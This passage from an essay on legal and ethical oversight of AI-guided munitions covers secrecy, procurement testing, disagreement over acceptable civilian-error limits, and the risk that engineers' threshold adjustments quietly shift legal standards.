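Outsiders can't easily check a secret weapon. Kwik and colleagues expect that armed forces may already be developing systems like the one they outline, but that secrecy would make it hard to test their framework on those systems. An army also has good reasons to hide a munition's weaknesses. For example, if an enemy learned that a munition doesn't attack tanks on dry roads, it would keep its tanks there.

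This justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from the army's own reviewers. Ethicists and lawyers with security clearance can examine the full results, while the government publishes who took part and what kinds of limit they set. Reviewers whose clearance and income depend on the ministry may hesitate to oppose it. A reviewer from another department, or from a close ally, would risk less by doing so.

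Commercial pressure may be harder to deal with. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the technology industry's habit of releasing products quickly and correcting them later has spread to military purchasing. A later software update can't help the people a faulty munition has already killed. Sari and Evans add that investors in these companies want rapid growth, so legal work can look like a cost and a delay.

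Companies also have a reason to comply, because their main customer won't buy a product it can't lawfully use. That incentive works only if the customer asks for proof. Assaad and Dorsey want states to buy only products that have been shown to comply. Using the specification for the valley, a ministry could require every bidder to report errors on civilian vehicles separately from overall accuracy, and then run its own tests on pictures no bidder had seen.

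Britain could do this through the "AI Model Arena", an online platform announced by its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre in November 2025, where suppliers can test their models on military tasks. If lawyers and ethicists chose some of those tasks, suppliers would learn early that the ministry cares how their models handle buses in the rain. A developer who reported that mud impairs its model would also be at less of a disadvantage, since the ministry would find the same fault in competitors' products.

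### When people disagree about values

Two governments may have the same test results and still choose different limits. At the 2022 workshop, the medical ethicist Jonathan Moreno compared this with nuclear weapons, for which countries have announced very different thresholds of use. Titus's framework allows for such differences, and the specification shows how much testing each limit would require. A government that allowed only 0.001 expected false engagements per mission would need about 15,000 error-free trials with five civilian vehicles in view, or about 3,000 with one. It could use the same method, and allies who fight together could adopt the stricter figure.

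Lowering the error rate won't settle every disagreement. Someone who believes that no machine should select a human being as a target will object to the weapon even at an error rate of one in a million. The specification therefore lists the permitted targets before any figures. A team that starts with error rates has already assumed that the weapon is acceptable in principle, and the ethicists should be free to reject that assumption.

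The people most at risk also take no part in setting the limits. ELSA labs are supposed to involve the general public as well as government, business and researchers, but the Dutch public doesn't live in the valley where the munition will search. An army can hardly consult enemy villagers about an attack, but it could ask aid workers or people who have lived through similar wars what its planners have overlooked. They might know, for example, that farmers move their harvest at night because the roads are safer then.

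### Whether technical adjustments change the law

The most serious challenge to this kind of cooperation is that it may quietly change the standards it is supposed to apply. In *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska (2026) studied AI systems that advise on targets and interviewed military practitioners from the United States and the Netherlands. The paper's term "techno-legal tinkering" refers to the continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of such systems, which also shifts what commanders regard as reasonable. Because each adjustment is expected to improve the system, existing faults can seem temporary and therefore tolerable.

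Klonowska found that software engineers already adjust systems at the front line to keep them working. Armed forces struggle to interpret the systems' confidence scores, and some have experimented with setting thresholds in advance so that frustrated users reject the systems less often. She warns that a confidence score doesn't translate directly into doubt in the legal sense. Developers also influence what counts as reasonable when they select the data and design the model.

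Her research concerns systems that advise people, but a changed threshold could matter even more in a weapon that strikes without further human action. Suppose operators complain that the munition in the valley misses too many tanks, and an engineer lowers its firing threshold from 0.80 to 0.75. It now finds more tanks, but its error rate for civilian vehicles rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. With five civilian vehicles in view, the expected number of false engagements rises from 0.01 to 0.03, though no lawyer has approved the higher risk. If several months pass without a disaster, people may come to see 0.03 as a level that reasonable commanders accept.

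If an engineer later changes a threshold in a way that breaks the agreed limit, a written specification offers some protection, because anyone who repeats the tests can see the breach. The engineer should be able to propose such a change but not approve it. The same rule should apply when the weapon stays the same but its purpose changes. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, a US system that began by analysing video. Its operators later adapted it for targeting, which a review of the original use would not have covered.

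The specification is open to the same criticism, however. The figure of 0.01 began as one team's judgement about one valley, and no treaty contains it. If lawyers copy it from one munition to the next, people may come to treat it as the legal definition of acceptable doubt. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) similarly argues that using AI in military operations is making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective.

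Practice has always determined what words such as "feasible" mean, even before armies had computers. It would still do so if nobody wrote down a figure, because the munition needs a firing threshold and somebody will choose one. However, Klonowska's criticism does show that engineers can end up making this choice without oversight from a court or parliament. A ministry can limit this by recording the reasons for each figure and giving it an expiry date. When a figure expires, the lawyers and ethicists should have to justify it again for the current weapon and setting, and the same limit on last year's munition shouldn't count as a reason.
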